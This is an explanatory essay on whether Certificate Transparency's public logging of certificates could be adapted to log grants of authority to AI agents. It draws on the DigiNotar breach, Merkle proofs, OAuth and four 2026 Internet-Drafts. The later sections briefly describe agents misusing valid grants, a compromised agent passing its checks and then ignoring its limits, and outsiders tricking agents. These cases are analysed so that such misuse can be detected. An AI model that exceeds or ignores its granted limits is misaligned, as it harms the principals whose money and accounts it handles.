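# Logging authority grants to AI agents instead of every agent action

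## What does Certificate Transparency record, and why does it leave out connections?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone by operating other services, such as reading mail, booking travel, changing code or paying bills. To do this, it needs authority that belongs to a person or an organisation. Anyone who wants to hold agents to account can record either what agents do with that authority, or who gave which agent what authority, for how long, and when it ended. The second record is far smaller, and it might be possible to publish it.

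The web already has a similar system, called Certificate Transparency (CT). Its public logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, but not the connections that people make to those websites. Engineers at Google started the project, and *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) set out its first specification.

### Certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

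When a browser opens an address that begins with "https", the server sends it a certificate, a small signed file that ties a domain name, such as example.org, to a public key. The matching private key stays on the server. The server uses it during the opening handshake of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, to prove that it is the one the certificate describes. The browser needs this proof because an encrypted connection could still lead to an impostor.

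A certificate authority, or CA, signs the certificate. Before signing, the CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to add a random value to the domain's public DNS records. A CA keeps its most important key, the root key, in a vault-like facility and uses it to sign intermediate certificates, whose keys sign the certificates of websites. Each browser has a list of the CAs it trusts, and it follows the signatures from the website's certificate until it reaches a root on that list.

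Browsers usually accept a certificate that chains to any root on their list, and this is the weak point. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues explain in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* that a single compromised certificate authority (CA) lets an attacker impersonate many valuable sites, if the attacker can also intercept traffic to them. A bank can buy every certificate from one careful CA and still be impersonated with a certificate from a CA it has never dealt with.

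In 2011, an intruder forged certificates at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (CA) that browsers trusted worldwide. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, traces the intruder from the outer network on 17 June to the CA servers on 1 July and the first forged certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the forgeries it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate valid for all of Google's subdomains, which attackers used to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. No auditor caught the certificate. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) recounts how someone in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, saw a browser warning and posted about it on a forum. The certificate's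 contents became public on 28 August, seven weeks after the first forgery.

DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them, so the absence of suspicious entries was not evidence that nothing had been forged. Fox-IT could list 531 forged certificates but had to describe the list as incomplete, because the servers also held serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. Because no one could tell what DigiNotar had signed, the only safe course was to revoke all its certificates and remove the company from browsers' lists of trusted authorities.

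The investigators measured how far the harm had spread from a record of the certificate's use. Browsers had asked DigiNotar's servers whether the Google certificate was still valid, and those requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. A record of issuance could have exposed the forgery in July, had one existed outside DigiNotar's reach.

### From request to browser

Before Certificate Transparency (CT), browser makers relied on outside audits of certificate authorities. According to the CT project's site, these audits focused more on operating practices and past performance than on technical correctness. CT lets anyone inspect the certificates themselves.

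Suppose the owner of example.org asks for a certificate. The CA checks control of the domain as before. The finished certificate has to carry evidence that a log has accepted it, but a log can accept only something that already exists. The CA therefore signs a *precertificate* first, which has the contents of the final certificate plus a "poison" extension, a field that makes browsers reject it. The signature still commits the CA, since wrongly issuing a precertificate counts as wrongly issuing the certificate under the 2013 specification.

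The CA submits the precertificate and the chain of certificates above it to several logs. Anyone may submit a chain, but a log accepts only those that end at one of its accepted roots. This keeps out spam and ties every entry to a CA that can be held responsible for it.

Each log immediately returns a *signed certificate timestamp* (SCT), the operator's signed commitment to add the entry within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. This period is usually 24 hours, according to the Certificate Transparency project's step-by-step guide. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows at most one minute for "static" logs, a newer and simpler design. The non-profit CA Let's Encrypt decided to run only static logs, and its *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) set 28 February 2026 as the shutdown date for its older ones. The issuing CA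 copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the site owner, who installs it as before.

Browsers enforce Certificate Transparency. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires embedded SCTs from two logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer, with at least two separate operators among them. A certificate that falls short fails to validate, although Chrome stops enforcing the rule if it has not refreshed its list of logs for 70 days. Chrome began enforcement in 2015 with certificates that involve extra identity checks, and in 2018 extended it to all certificates issued after 30 April of that year. Stark and colleagues, most of them at Google, attribute the smooth rollout partly to the small number of CAs that could do the work for everybody else. Firefox took much longer. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency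 is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, announced the change in February 2025, nearly twelve years after the first specification. Chrome has since put pressure on CAs directly. DigiCert (2026), a large CA, told its customers that Chrome's rules required CAs to log all TLS certificates by 15 June 2026.

A *monitor* is a program that downloads every new log entry and searches for names its users care about. If a monitor finds a certificate for google.com that Google did not order, Google can ask the CA to revoke it, and browser makers can drop a CA that keeps making such mistakes. The 2013 specification gave one merge delay as the longest time a logged forgery could be in use before it was open to inspection. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the 2021 revision by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, corrected this to two merge delays, because a log may serve a snapshot of itself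 that is already one merge delay old. With a 24-hour merge delay, the maximum is two days, compared with seven weeks in the DigiNotar case.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

If a log's operator could edit it without being noticed, DigiNotar's problem would recur on another company's servers. CT logs therefore store their entries in a *Merkle tree*, a structure made of hashes. A hash function turns any input into a short fixed-length value (32 bytes for SHA-256, the function CT began with), and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value.

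Take a log with eight entries, d0 to d7. The log hashes each entry to get a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains, the root R:

```
                    R
             /             \
         H0123             H4567
         /   \             /   \
      H01     H23       H45     H67
      / \     / \       / \     / \
    H0   H1 H2   H3   H4   H5 H6   H7
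```

Written out, with ‖ for joining two strings of bytes:

- a leaf is H5 = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ d5)
- an inner node is H45 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ H4 ‖ H5)

The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off an inner node as an entry. The operator signs R together with the number of entries and the time, and the result is the *signed tree head*.

Now suppose someone holds entry d5 and wants to know whether it is really in the log. Downloading all eight entries is unnecessary. The log supplies three hashes, H4, H67 and H0123, and these three are the *inclusion proof*. The checker then does the following:

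1. Hash d5 to get H5.
2. Combine H4 and H5 to get H45.
3. Combine H45 and H67 to get H4567.
4. Combine H0123 and H4567, and compare the result with the signed R.

If the two values match, d5 is in the tree, because faking the match would require breaking the hash function. Each pair must be hashed in the right order, which the entry's position determines. Position 5 is 101 in binary, and reading from the right, a 1 puts the supplied hash on the left and a 0 puts it on the right. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a billion entries is about thirty hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

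An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log at one moment. To check that the operator hasn't changed or removed older entries, a monitor needs a *consistency proof*. Suppose the monitor kept the signed root from when the log had six entries, which was SHA-256(0x01 ‖ H0123 ‖ H45). The log now has eight entries and supplies H45, H67 and H0123. The monitor rebuilds the old root from H0123 and H45, and the new root from all three hashes. If both match the signed roots, the operator has added two entries without changing or removing any of the first six.

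An operator could still pass both proofs while maintaining two internally consistent trees, showing one to monitors and the other to a victim. People would discover this only by comparing the tree heads they had received. The 2013 specification expected people to make this comparison and presented Merkle trees as a way to avoid trusting logs blindly. The 2021 revision, however, describes the comparison as an area of active research and concludes that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

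Browsers rely heavily on that trust. Firefox does not check Merkle proofs at all. "We can just verify the SCTs as counter-signatures", Keeler wrote, conceding that the design is complicated for the security it delivers in practice. But browsers have a good reason not to ask logs for proofs. The request would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting, so Laurie and colleagues prefer that the website send the proof itself.

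Google (2026) is developing Merkle Tree Certificates for Chrome, in which compact Merkle proofs replace the usual chain of signatures. The immediate motive is size, since signatures that resist quantum computers are large. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, adds that the design builds transparency into issuance. Logging would then be part of making a certificate, where today it is an extra step that yields a receipt.

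### Why the log stops at issuance

A CT log could in principle have recorded connections, but the volume alone is a reason not to. Let's Encrypt was frequently issuing ten million certificates a day in late 2025, or about 300 million a month, according to *10 years* (2025), the anniversary account by its parent organisation, ISRG. Earlier that year, Let's Encrypt servers were answering up to 340 billion requests a month from software checking whether a certificate was still valid, as Aas reports in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025). That is more than a thousand requests for each certificate issued, and there were even more connections than requests, because software reuses an answer for a while and some browsers never send these requests. Shrinking certificate lifetimes push up the number of certificates, but a log of connections would still grow at least a thousand times as fast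 as a log of certificates.

Those validity requests also show what is wrong with recording connections even where storage is cheap. Each request told Let's Encrypt which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Let's Encrypt did not keep the information, but it could have kept it by accident, or a court could have ordered it to. It switched the service off in August 2025, mainly for this reason, and now publishes lists of revoked certificates that anyone can download without revealing which site they have in mind. A public log of connections would have given everyone the information that Let's Encrypt did not want even one CA to hold. (Certificate logs leak something too, namely the names of servers that their owners might prefer to keep quiet.)

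Logging connections would create problems of volume and privacy. Leaving connections out does little damage because a forged certificate is wrong from the moment the CA signs it. The domain's owner is best placed to judge a certificate's log entry, and can do so from the entry alone. Google did not need to see any connections to know that it had never ordered a certificate from DigiNotar. One log entry would have covered all 298,140 addresses, and the evidence against the certificate would have been the same whichever address the attackers reached first.

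The log has to show the whole certificate for the same reason. People proposed ways to hide domain names while CT was under development, but Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, the documentation of the open-source project behind Chrome, rejects them all because an attacker could hide a forgery the same way. It also reports that CT has exposed problems at many CAs, often problems the CAs had not noticed. It gives no count of these, and Chromium is hardly neutral, but the claim fits the DigiNotar case, where the CA learned what it had signed only after others did.

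CT logs do not prevent misissuance, and Laurie and colleagues point out that they do not detect it either. Domain owners and other interested parties have to check the logs, and some may not. Even a valid SCT does not guarantee that a certificate was properly issued, since the domain owner might not have checked the log, or the CA might have refused to revoke the certificate. CT also does not assess what a website does with a valid certificate. If a fraudulent shop registers its own domain and obtains a certificate for it, the log entry is correct, because the certificate certifies only that the key belongs to that domain, which is true.

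### Agents, grants and OAuth

An AI agent's authority is similar to a certificate but has more parts. Suppose Ana wants a travel-booking agent to arrange her trip to a conference in Lisbon. The agent needs to know when she is free and be able to pay. Ana is the *principal*, the person whose authority the agent uses. She makes two *grants*. One lets the agent read her calendar for thirty days. The other lets it charge her payment card up to €600, for flights and hotels only, until the end of the month. A grant's *scope* is what it allows: the operations (read, charge), the resources (this calendar, this card) and the limits (€600, flights and hotels only).

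Ana does not give the agent her calendar password, which would let it do anything she can do. Most large online services use OAuth instead, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account held with another. In its most common form it runs like this:

1. The company behind the agent registers it with the calendar provider, which assigns it an identifier.
2. The agent sends Ana to the provider's *authorization server* with a list of the scopes it wants.
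3. Ana signs in there and sees a consent screen that names the agent and the scopes. She approves.
4. The authorization server gives the agent a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an *access token*.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request it sends to the calendar service, which checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

Ana's click on the consent screen is the grant, and the token is the *credential* that proves it. The authorization server is the *issuer*, like a CA on the web, and the calendar service is the *relying party*, like the browser. An access token often expires within an hour or so. Many issuers also provide a *refresh token*, which lets the agent get new access tokens for weeks or months without asking Ana again, so one grant can outlast hundreds of access tokens. The grant ends when it expires or when Ana withdraws it in her account settings (*revocation*).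 Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

OAuth scopes tend to be coarse. In the basic standard, a scope is a short text label that the provider defines, such as one for read-only access to calendars. A limit such as "up to €600, on travel, this month" needs a richer format or a separate rule at the bank.

Two kinds of record could cover Ana's trip. A *grant log* is an append-only record of grants and revocations, built like a CT log and public unless someone restricts it. It would hold two entries for Ana, each recording which agent received authority, from which principal, through which issuer, with what scope and until when. If she revoked the card grant early, there would be a third entry. An *action log* is a record of each operation the agent carries out, kept by the agent's developer, the calendar service or the bank. For the same trip, it would list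 every calendar lookup, fare search and card charge, including the charge for a €580 hotel room that Ana may not have wanted.

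## What would a public log of agent grants contain, and who would enforce it?

Four proposals from 2026 apply the log design of Certificate Transparency (CT) to AI agents. All four are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet standards, and which expire after six months unless updated. The IETF has endorsed none of them, and the "Standards Track" label on two of them is only the status they are intended to reach. None comes from a browser maker, a bank or a large online service. This matters because CT depends on browsers to enforce it, and an agent log would need enforcers too.

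### Agent PKI: the grant as a certificate

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)*, proposes the design closest to CT. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority (CA), which issues every agent a certificate that expires after an hour by default. The certificate holds the agent's public key and address. It also lists the tools the agent may use, how much it may spend per transaction and per period, and how many requests it may send, so it is both an identity document and a grant.

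Issuance in the second version of the draft, dated 26 August 2026, runs like this:

1. The agent generates a key pair and sends the CA a request, with evidence about its model, its software and the organisation it belongs to.
2. The CA checks the evidence and calculates a trust score between 0 and 100.
3. The CA builds the certificate and submits it to at least one log.
4. The log returns a *signed agent timestamp*, the counterpart of CT's signed certificate timestamp.
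5. The CA embeds the timestamp in the certificate and delivers it to the agent.

Relying parties must reject any certificate without a valid timestamp. For sensitive operations, they should ask for timestamps from two independent logs.

Step 5 does not work as written. The log signs a hash of the certificate it received, but embedding the timestamp changes the certificate and therefore its hash. A relying party that hashes the finished certificate gets a value that no log has signed. CT solved this problem with the precertificate, but Sharif's draft has neither a precertificate nor a rule for removing the timestamp before hashing. One extra rule would fix this, but two programmers working from the current text could easily build systems that reject each other's certificates.

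### Delegation receipts: the user signs

Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, is concerned with the company that operates the agent. Ana may agree to let her travel agent arrange one trip, and the operator may then instruct it to do something else. Today the only record of what she agreed to is usually the operator's own. Nelson therefore has the user sign the grant with her own private key. The signed receipt contains:

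- the operations and resources the agent may use, and those it may not
- prohibitions that hold whatever the operator later instructs
- a start time and an end time
- a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent
- the user's public key and signature

After Ana signs, the receipt goes to an append-only log, which timestamps it and returns an inclusion proof. The agent must wait for that proof before acting. This is stricter than CT, where browsers accept a log's promise to add the entry. If the agent later needs to do something outside its scope, it can ask Ana for a one-off receipt for that action. Schrock builds a separate protocol around this idea.

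Nelson requires only a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. This is weaker than CT's Merkle tree. Changing an old entry breaks the chain, but proving that an old entry belongs to it means working through every later entry, whereas a Merkle tree needs only a short inclusion proof. Nelson recommends a CT-compatible format but doesn't require it.

The hash in the log is meant to show whether the operator has changed the instructions since Ana signed. The log doesn't hold the instructions themselves, and the operator's software supplies the current ones for comparison, so a dishonest operator could give the checking program the old instructions and the model the new ones. Nelson's remedy is special hardware that measures which software is running. The existing prototype, which Nelson labels alpha, still simulates that hardware in software.

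Nelson's draft bans natural language from the scope fields because a phrase such as "manage email" has no definite meaning. Structured fields can still contradict each other. The draft's sample receipt lets an agent write to a calendar but also contains the prohibition "deny:write:*", which the draft elsewhere defines as a ban on writing to any resource. An agent that applied both rules would refuse to add a meeting to the calendar.

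This is the draft's eleventh version, from June 2026, and it expires on 15 December. Nelson describes it as an individual submission in *Individual Submission — draft-nelson-agent-delegation-receipts*, a message asking an IETF working group for comments.

### Two logs of identity

The other two designs mostly record which agents exist. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) describes a registry that issues signed credentials to agents and logs each new identity and credential. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) requires a log entry whenever an agent goes through one of five events: creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation or revocation. The agent's authority is in a separate certificate, specified in a companion draft (Hood, 2026), and operators may leave these certificates out of the log. The IETF's database lists Hood's log draft, like Sharif's draft, as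 an individual document with no recorded consensus. Hood's log draft lapsed on 27 November 2026.

| | Sharif: Agent PKI | Nelson: delegation receipts | Fane: OpenA2A AIP | Hood: AGTP-LOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in the log | The agent's certificate | A hash of the signed receipt | Identity and credential events, contents unspecified | The agent's founding document and changes of status |
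| Agent | Address and public key | No required field | Short identifier made from its key | Hash of the founding document |
| Principal | Optional text field | A public key, without a name | No field specified for the log | No separate field; the issuing platform is named |
| Scope | Tools, spending limits, request limits | In the receipt, so hidden behind the hash | In the credential, as labels such as "payment:process" | In a separate certificate, logged only if the operator chooses |
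| Expiry | One hour by default | In the receipt | Not specified for the log | None; the identity is permanent until revoked |
| Revocation | Kept outside the log | Logged, with the user's signature | In the provider's own audit log | Logged |
| Who runs the log | Someone independent of the CAs | Unspecified, preferably several parties | The registry that issues the credentials | The platform that issues the identities |
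| Who must refuse an unlogged agent | The relying party | The agent itself | Nobody | The relying party, unless the agent uses another route to trust |

Nelson's draft is inconsistent about whether the log in Ana's case would contain the full receipt or only its hash. The list of log fields includes only the hash, but the security chapter warns operators that their instructions may become public because the log publishes the receipt. The check on sub-delegated receipts also fetches the parent receipt from the log.

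### A full entry for the travel agent

None of the four logs would record Ana's card grant in a form that she could easily find and read. An entry that did so could look like this, combining fields from the drafts with a few additions:

```
type            grant
grant id        4f9a61c07be25d13
issuer          auth.bank.example
principal       ana@mail.example
agent           agent://trips.example/travel/booking/a1b2c3
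agent key       SHA-256 hash of the agent's public key (32 bytes)
accepted by     cards.bank.example
operation       charge
resource        payment card 1
limits          600.00 EUR in total; airlines and hotels only
valid from      2026-12-07 09:14 UTC
valid until     2026-12-31 23:59 UTC
sub-delegation  not allowed
signature       by the issuer, over all the fields above
```

The log would add a position and a timestamp. If Ana withdrew the grant on 12 December, a second entry would contain the same grant id, the type "revocation" and the time. Neither entry would include a flight, a hotel or a price she paid.

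The entry reveals that Ana has an account at this bank, uses this travel company and plans to spend up to €600 in December. A sensible bank would not publish that about its customers. Logging less, for example only a hash of the grant, would reveal less but would also change what the log can do.

### What a hash can and cannot show

A log that holds only the SHA-256 hash of each grant is enough to settle disputes between parties who already have the grant. If the travel company later claims that Ana agreed to €6,000, she can hash her copy of the grant, ask for an inclusion proof and show anyone that the grant existed on 7 December with a limit of €600. The company can use the same entry if Ana denies having made the grant.

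Suppose a thief wants to read Ana's mail. The thief generates a new key pair, writes a receipt that allows an agent to read everything in her mailbox, signs it with the new key and logs its hash. Ana can't find this entry because she would need the forged receipt to recognise its hash, and she doesn't know the receipt exists. Nelson's entries also contain a hash of the submitter's public key, so if Ana submits her receipts herself, she can search for her own key and notice if someone has stolen and used it. That search would miss the thief's entry, which was submitted under a different key.

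| What the entry holds | Can Ana prove a grant she has a copy of? | Can she spot use of her stolen key? | Can she spot a forgery made with another key? | What can a stranger learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the grant | Yes | No | No | That some grant exists |
| Hash of the grant and hash of the signing key | Yes | Yes, but not what the thief granted | No | Which grants share a key |
| The full grant with her name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Everything in the grant |

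The forged DigiNotar certificate would have been discoverable in a CT log because it had to name Google's domain for browsers to accept it on Google's sites. In a grant log, the field that principals search must likewise be the field that the service acts on. If cards.bank.example uses the "principal" field to decide whose card to charge, a forger who wants to charge Ana's card has to write Ana's name there. If the service ignores the field, the forger can leave it blank and Ana's search will miss the grant.

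Agent PKI has this property for organisations. An agent's address begins with its organisation's domain, relying parties use that domain to choose which CA to check against, and the organisation can search the log for it. People are not covered, because the field for the human principal is optional free text. Nelson's receipts have no field for a name. Nelson's draft checks a receipt's signature with the public key inside the receipt, so the thief can sign a receipt with their own key and it will pass. Fane's draft describes the same problem in a different setting. A response that verifies only under the key it contains "proves possession of some key, not of the agent's bound key", so the checker has to look up the right key elsewhere. Nelson's protocol would likewise need a directory of people's keys, and someone would have to keep false entries out of it.

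A public log might let Ana find her entries while hiding them from strangers, and messaging apps have tried this with encryption keys. Replacing her e-mail address with its hash would not work, because anyone who knows or guesses the address can compute the same hash.

### Choosing the other fields

The scope has to be precise enough for a principal to judge. Fane's "payment:process" label would be the same for a €600 limit and a €60,000 limit, so Ana would learn only that some agent may spend her money. Agent PKI can express the amount, but "airlines and hotels only" would have to go in a free-text field, which a bank's software might not be able to interpret.

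The agent's identifier has to be long enough that two agents cannot share one. Fane forms it from the first eight hexadecimal digits of a hash of the agent's key, which allows about 4.3 billion values. By the birthday calculation, there is an even chance that two of the first 77,000 agents share an identifier. Someone could also copy a particular agent's identifier by generating keys until one matched, which would take a few billion tries and is feasible on an ordinary computer. A log entry with that identifier alone would not show which agent received the grant. The full 32-byte hash, as in the entry above, avoids this.

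The log should leave out fields that reveal how an agent behaves, such as the trust score that Agent PKI puts in every certificate. In Sharif's scheme, services report back to the CA, which adjusts the score. A successful operation adds between half a point and 2 points, a policy violation subtracts 10 to 25, and the score typically falls by 2 points an hour while the agent has nothing to report. Agents renew their certificates about every half hour, and each renewal adds a public log entry with the latest score. A competitor who followed one agent through the log could estimate when it was busy and guess when it had broken a rule, so the log would contain a rough summary of the actions it was supposed to leave out.

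Who runs the log matters as much as which fields it contains. DigiNotar kept its records on servers that the intruder controlled. In Fane's and Hood's designs, the issuer of the identities or credentials also runs the log. Hood presents this as a strength, because an agent cannot forge or delete its own history if the platform signs every entry. This defends well against a misbehaving agent, but CT was built to expose misbehaving issuers. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could log a fraudulent identity, refuse valid ones or show different logs to different people, and defers to a future version the outside witnesses who might catch this. Sharif requires log operators to be independent of the CAs, though the log in the draft's sample certificate has the same company name as the CA.

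### Who would turn an unlogged agent away?

An issuer that wants to hide a grant will not log it voluntarily, so the log can be complete only if services refuse unlogged grants. This takes a service little work. When an agent presents a credential, the service checks that the issuer's signature is valid, that the timestamp comes from a log it trusts, and that the request falls within the grant's scope. It does not need to contact the log, so the log's operator learns nothing about what the agent is doing.

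Only Agent PKI makes this a general rule. Under Fane's draft, a relying party can verify a credential offline, and a credential that the registry never logged passes the same check as any other. Hood requires relying parties to check the log for agents that depend on it, but treats the log as one of three equivalent routes to trust, so a platform can avoid logging by choosing a route that doesn't require it. Nelson leaves the checking to the agent itself, which must run up to fifteen checks before each action. Nelson concedes that a compromised agent could call the checker, receive approval and then ignore the limits, and proposes blocking this in the operating system's kernel. None of this stops a different program that has stolen Ana's password and doesn't use receipts.

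Even Agent PKI's rule applies only where services adopt it. CT needed only a handful of browser makers, and Chrome could impose the rule on the whole web because website owners could not risk losing Chrome's users. An agent log would depend on separate decisions by thousands of calendar services, banks, shops and software companies. They would also have less incentive to enforce the rule, since a shop that rejects an unlogged agent turns away a customer, whereas a browser protects its own users by rejecting an unlogged certificate. Sharif's threat analysis rates the risk of agents exceeding their permissions as high if services treat checking them as optional, and I expect many services would treat the log check that way too. Card networks, large identity providers and cloud platforms could impose a rule on many services at once, but the drafts give them no particular reason to do so.

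Strict refusal also makes the log a point of failure. Agent PKI's certificates last an hour by default, and agents should renew them halfway through. If every log went down, certificates would start expiring after about thirty minutes, and all of them would expire within the hour. Nelson's agents are not allowed to act when they cannot confirm that a receipt is still valid. Browsers are less strict, and Chrome stops enforcing CT when its list of logs is too old.

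A harder problem is that agents can use credentials meant for people or ordinary programs:

- **API keys.** A service gives a developer a long random string, and any program that sends the string gets access. The service may have no record of which agent is using it.
- **Shared passwords.** If Ana types her password into the travel agent's settings, the calendar service sees Ana signing in. No grant takes place, so there is nothing to log.
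- **Ordinary bearer tokens.** Unless the service insists on a log timestamp, a token from an unlogged grant works as well as one from a logged grant.

Sharif notes that agents today mostly use bearer tokens and API keys, and Fane's protocol supports both. A browser can demand a logged certificate from every public website because every secure website has a certificate anyway, but a calendar service cannot demand an agent certificate from every visitor because its human users have none. An agent with Ana's password also looks much like Ana. The service could insist on sign-in methods that people cannot hand over, or try to recognise agents by their behaviour, but the log cannot help with either. If Ana searched the log and found nothing, she could therefore conclude that no agent has a grant that works at the services enforcing the log, but an agent could still be using her accounts.

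### One issuer or many?

On the web, a domain owner has to watch every trusted CA, because nearly any of them can issue a certificate for the domain. With OAuth, Ana's calendar service normally accepts tokens only from its own authorization server, so an intruder at another company can't make tokens for her calendar. The provider already records every grant it makes through the proper process, and it can show Ana the list in her account settings. For a single service, this private dashboard gives her most of what a public log would, without revealing to strangers which bank she uses.

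A dashboard does depend on the provider's honesty and security. An intruder who steals the authorization server's signing key can make tokens that never appear in its database, so Ana's list would look normal. In principle, if the calendar service refused any token whose grant wasn't in a public log, the intruder would have to leave an entry. But the calendar service and its authorization server usually belong to the same company, and an intruder who controls one may be able to switch off the check in the other. With CT, the browser that checks a certificate comes from a different company than the CA that signed it. Agent grants often have no such outside check, so a public log would add less protection for them than CT does for the web.

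Agent PKI is closer to OAuth than to the web in this respect. Each CA may issue only for its own organisation's domain. Relying parties keep a list of the organisations they deal with and each one's CAs, and must refuse agents from anyone else, so a rogue CA at one company cannot create an agent that claims to work for another. The log remains useful against an intruder or a dishonest employee at the organisation's own CA. It also helps against lookalike domains, such as cybersec-ai.co.uk posing as cybersecai.co.uk, although a lookalike's certificates work only if it gets onto a relying party's list.

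These lists are safe but laborious to set up, because Sharif requires each pair of organisations to verify each other's identity and exchange keys in advance. A thousand organisations that all deal with each other would need 499,500 such agreements. A shared list of issuers that everyone accepts would avoid most of this work, and is how browsers came to trust so many CAs. Agent PKI already has a single root CA above all the organisations' CAs. A service that accepted anything leading back to that root would bring back the web's weakness, because any one compromised CA could then create agents in anyone's name.

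Public logging would add most in a system with many issuers, where services accept credentials from other organisations. Agent credentials show signs of moving in that direction. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes adding a signed history to OAuth tokens to show which issuer added each party in the delegation chain. This history would be unnecessary if tokens always stayed with one issuer.

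Suppose Ana's employer lets three agent platforms issue credentials in its name, and hundreds of airlines, hotels and suppliers accept them. Each platform can show the employer a dashboard of the credentials it has issued. If an intruder tricked or broke into a fourth platform and used it to issue a credential in the employer's name, none of the three dashboards would show it, and a hotel that received it would have little reason to check with the employer. If hotels refused unlogged credentials, the intruder would have to log the forgery to use it there, and the employer could find it by searching one log for its own domain. The entry would also expose less than Ana's card grant did, because it could name the company as the principal and leave Ana out.

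## Which misuse would a record of grants reveal, and which would it miss?

Ana's employer could find the forged credential because the log entry was false. But much misuse of agents involves no false entry. An agent can delete a database or pay a scammer using only the authority its principal gave it, and the log will then accurately record the grant but not the damage.

Misuse falls into five classes. The grant may be forged, broader than the task needs, or still in force after the task is over. Someone may have stolen the credential that proves the grant. Finally, the agent may do harm even when the grant and credential have none of these problems, because an outsider tricked it, it made a mistake, or its operator intended the harm.

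| Misuse | What a grant log shows | What an action log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forged grant | An entry the principal doesn't recognise, possibly before any harm | Activity that looks authorised |
| Grant broader than the task needs | The full scope, but not the task | Which permissions the agent has used, and so which it could do without |
| Grant left in force too long | The expiry date, or the lack of one, and any revocation | When the agent last used the grant |
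| Stolen credential | A correct entry | Use from an unfamiliar place or in an unusual pattern |
| Harmful use of a valid grant | A correct entry | The harmful operation, if the log is detailed enough |

### Forged, excessive, outdated and stolen authority

A grant log works best against forged grants. If services refuse unlogged credentials, a forger has to log the grant, which gives the principal a chance to object before any harm occurs. An action log records nothing until the forger acts, and then it shows the activity as authorised because the service accepted the credential. Consent phishing, in which an attacker persuades the principal to approve a malicious agent, is harder to catch because the grant is real and the principal may remember making it.

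A log entry can accurately record a grant that is too broad, so a reader has to compare the entry with the task, which is not in the log, to notice the excess. Suppose the travel agent had asked to edit Ana's calendar as well as read it. Ana knows she only asked it to find her free dates, so she could tell from the entry that it doesn't need to edit. A stranger reading the same entry might assume the agent was also entering her flights. An action log would help Ana decide whether to keep the grant. If the agent has held both permissions for three weeks and has only read the calendar, she can withdraw the permission to edit.

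A record of grants only partly reveals which ones stay in force too long. A program can flag every grant with no expiry date, but if a grant made for a trip is valid until the 31st, only someone who knows that the trip ended on the 12th can tell that the grant has outlasted its purpose. An outdated grant does no harm by itself, but it gives a thief or a malfunctioning agent more time to do harm. The dates themselves also need checking, and Burls (2026), in *Merkle Tree Agent Certificates (MTAC)*, an Internet-Draft for issuing agent credentials in batches, warns programmers not to assume that a credential's start date comes before its end date.

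If a thief steals a credential, the log entry for the grant remains correct in every field. An investigator can use it to see what the thief could have done and until when, which helps to contain the damage, but it doesn't reveal the theft. Sharif's Agent PKI is a partial exception because it logs every renewal. If a thief managed to renew a stolen certificate alongside the real agent, the number of entries would roughly double, and the organisation might notice. It would be better to make stolen credentials useless. In Burls' design, an issuer can tie a credential to a private key, which the agent must prove it holds. This is optional, and without it the agent holds an ordinary bearer credential.

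The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 shows how these classes can combine. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) calls it possibly the largest financial theft ever. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the exchange's incident report:

1. In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer worked on and with whom.
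2. In September, the attackers approached another engineer with a fake job offer, and after several interviews sent a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and then they moved on to other currencies.

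A grant log would probably have missed the last step, because stolen credentials have normally been issued under real grants. Excessive authority may also have contributed. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, listed "an over-broad deployment permission" among the attackers' means in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Binance's co-CEO, Yi He, acknowledged on 28 November that the exchange had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). A day later, InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reported that she had said those permissions might have contributed to the theft, and that the final technical cause was still unknown.

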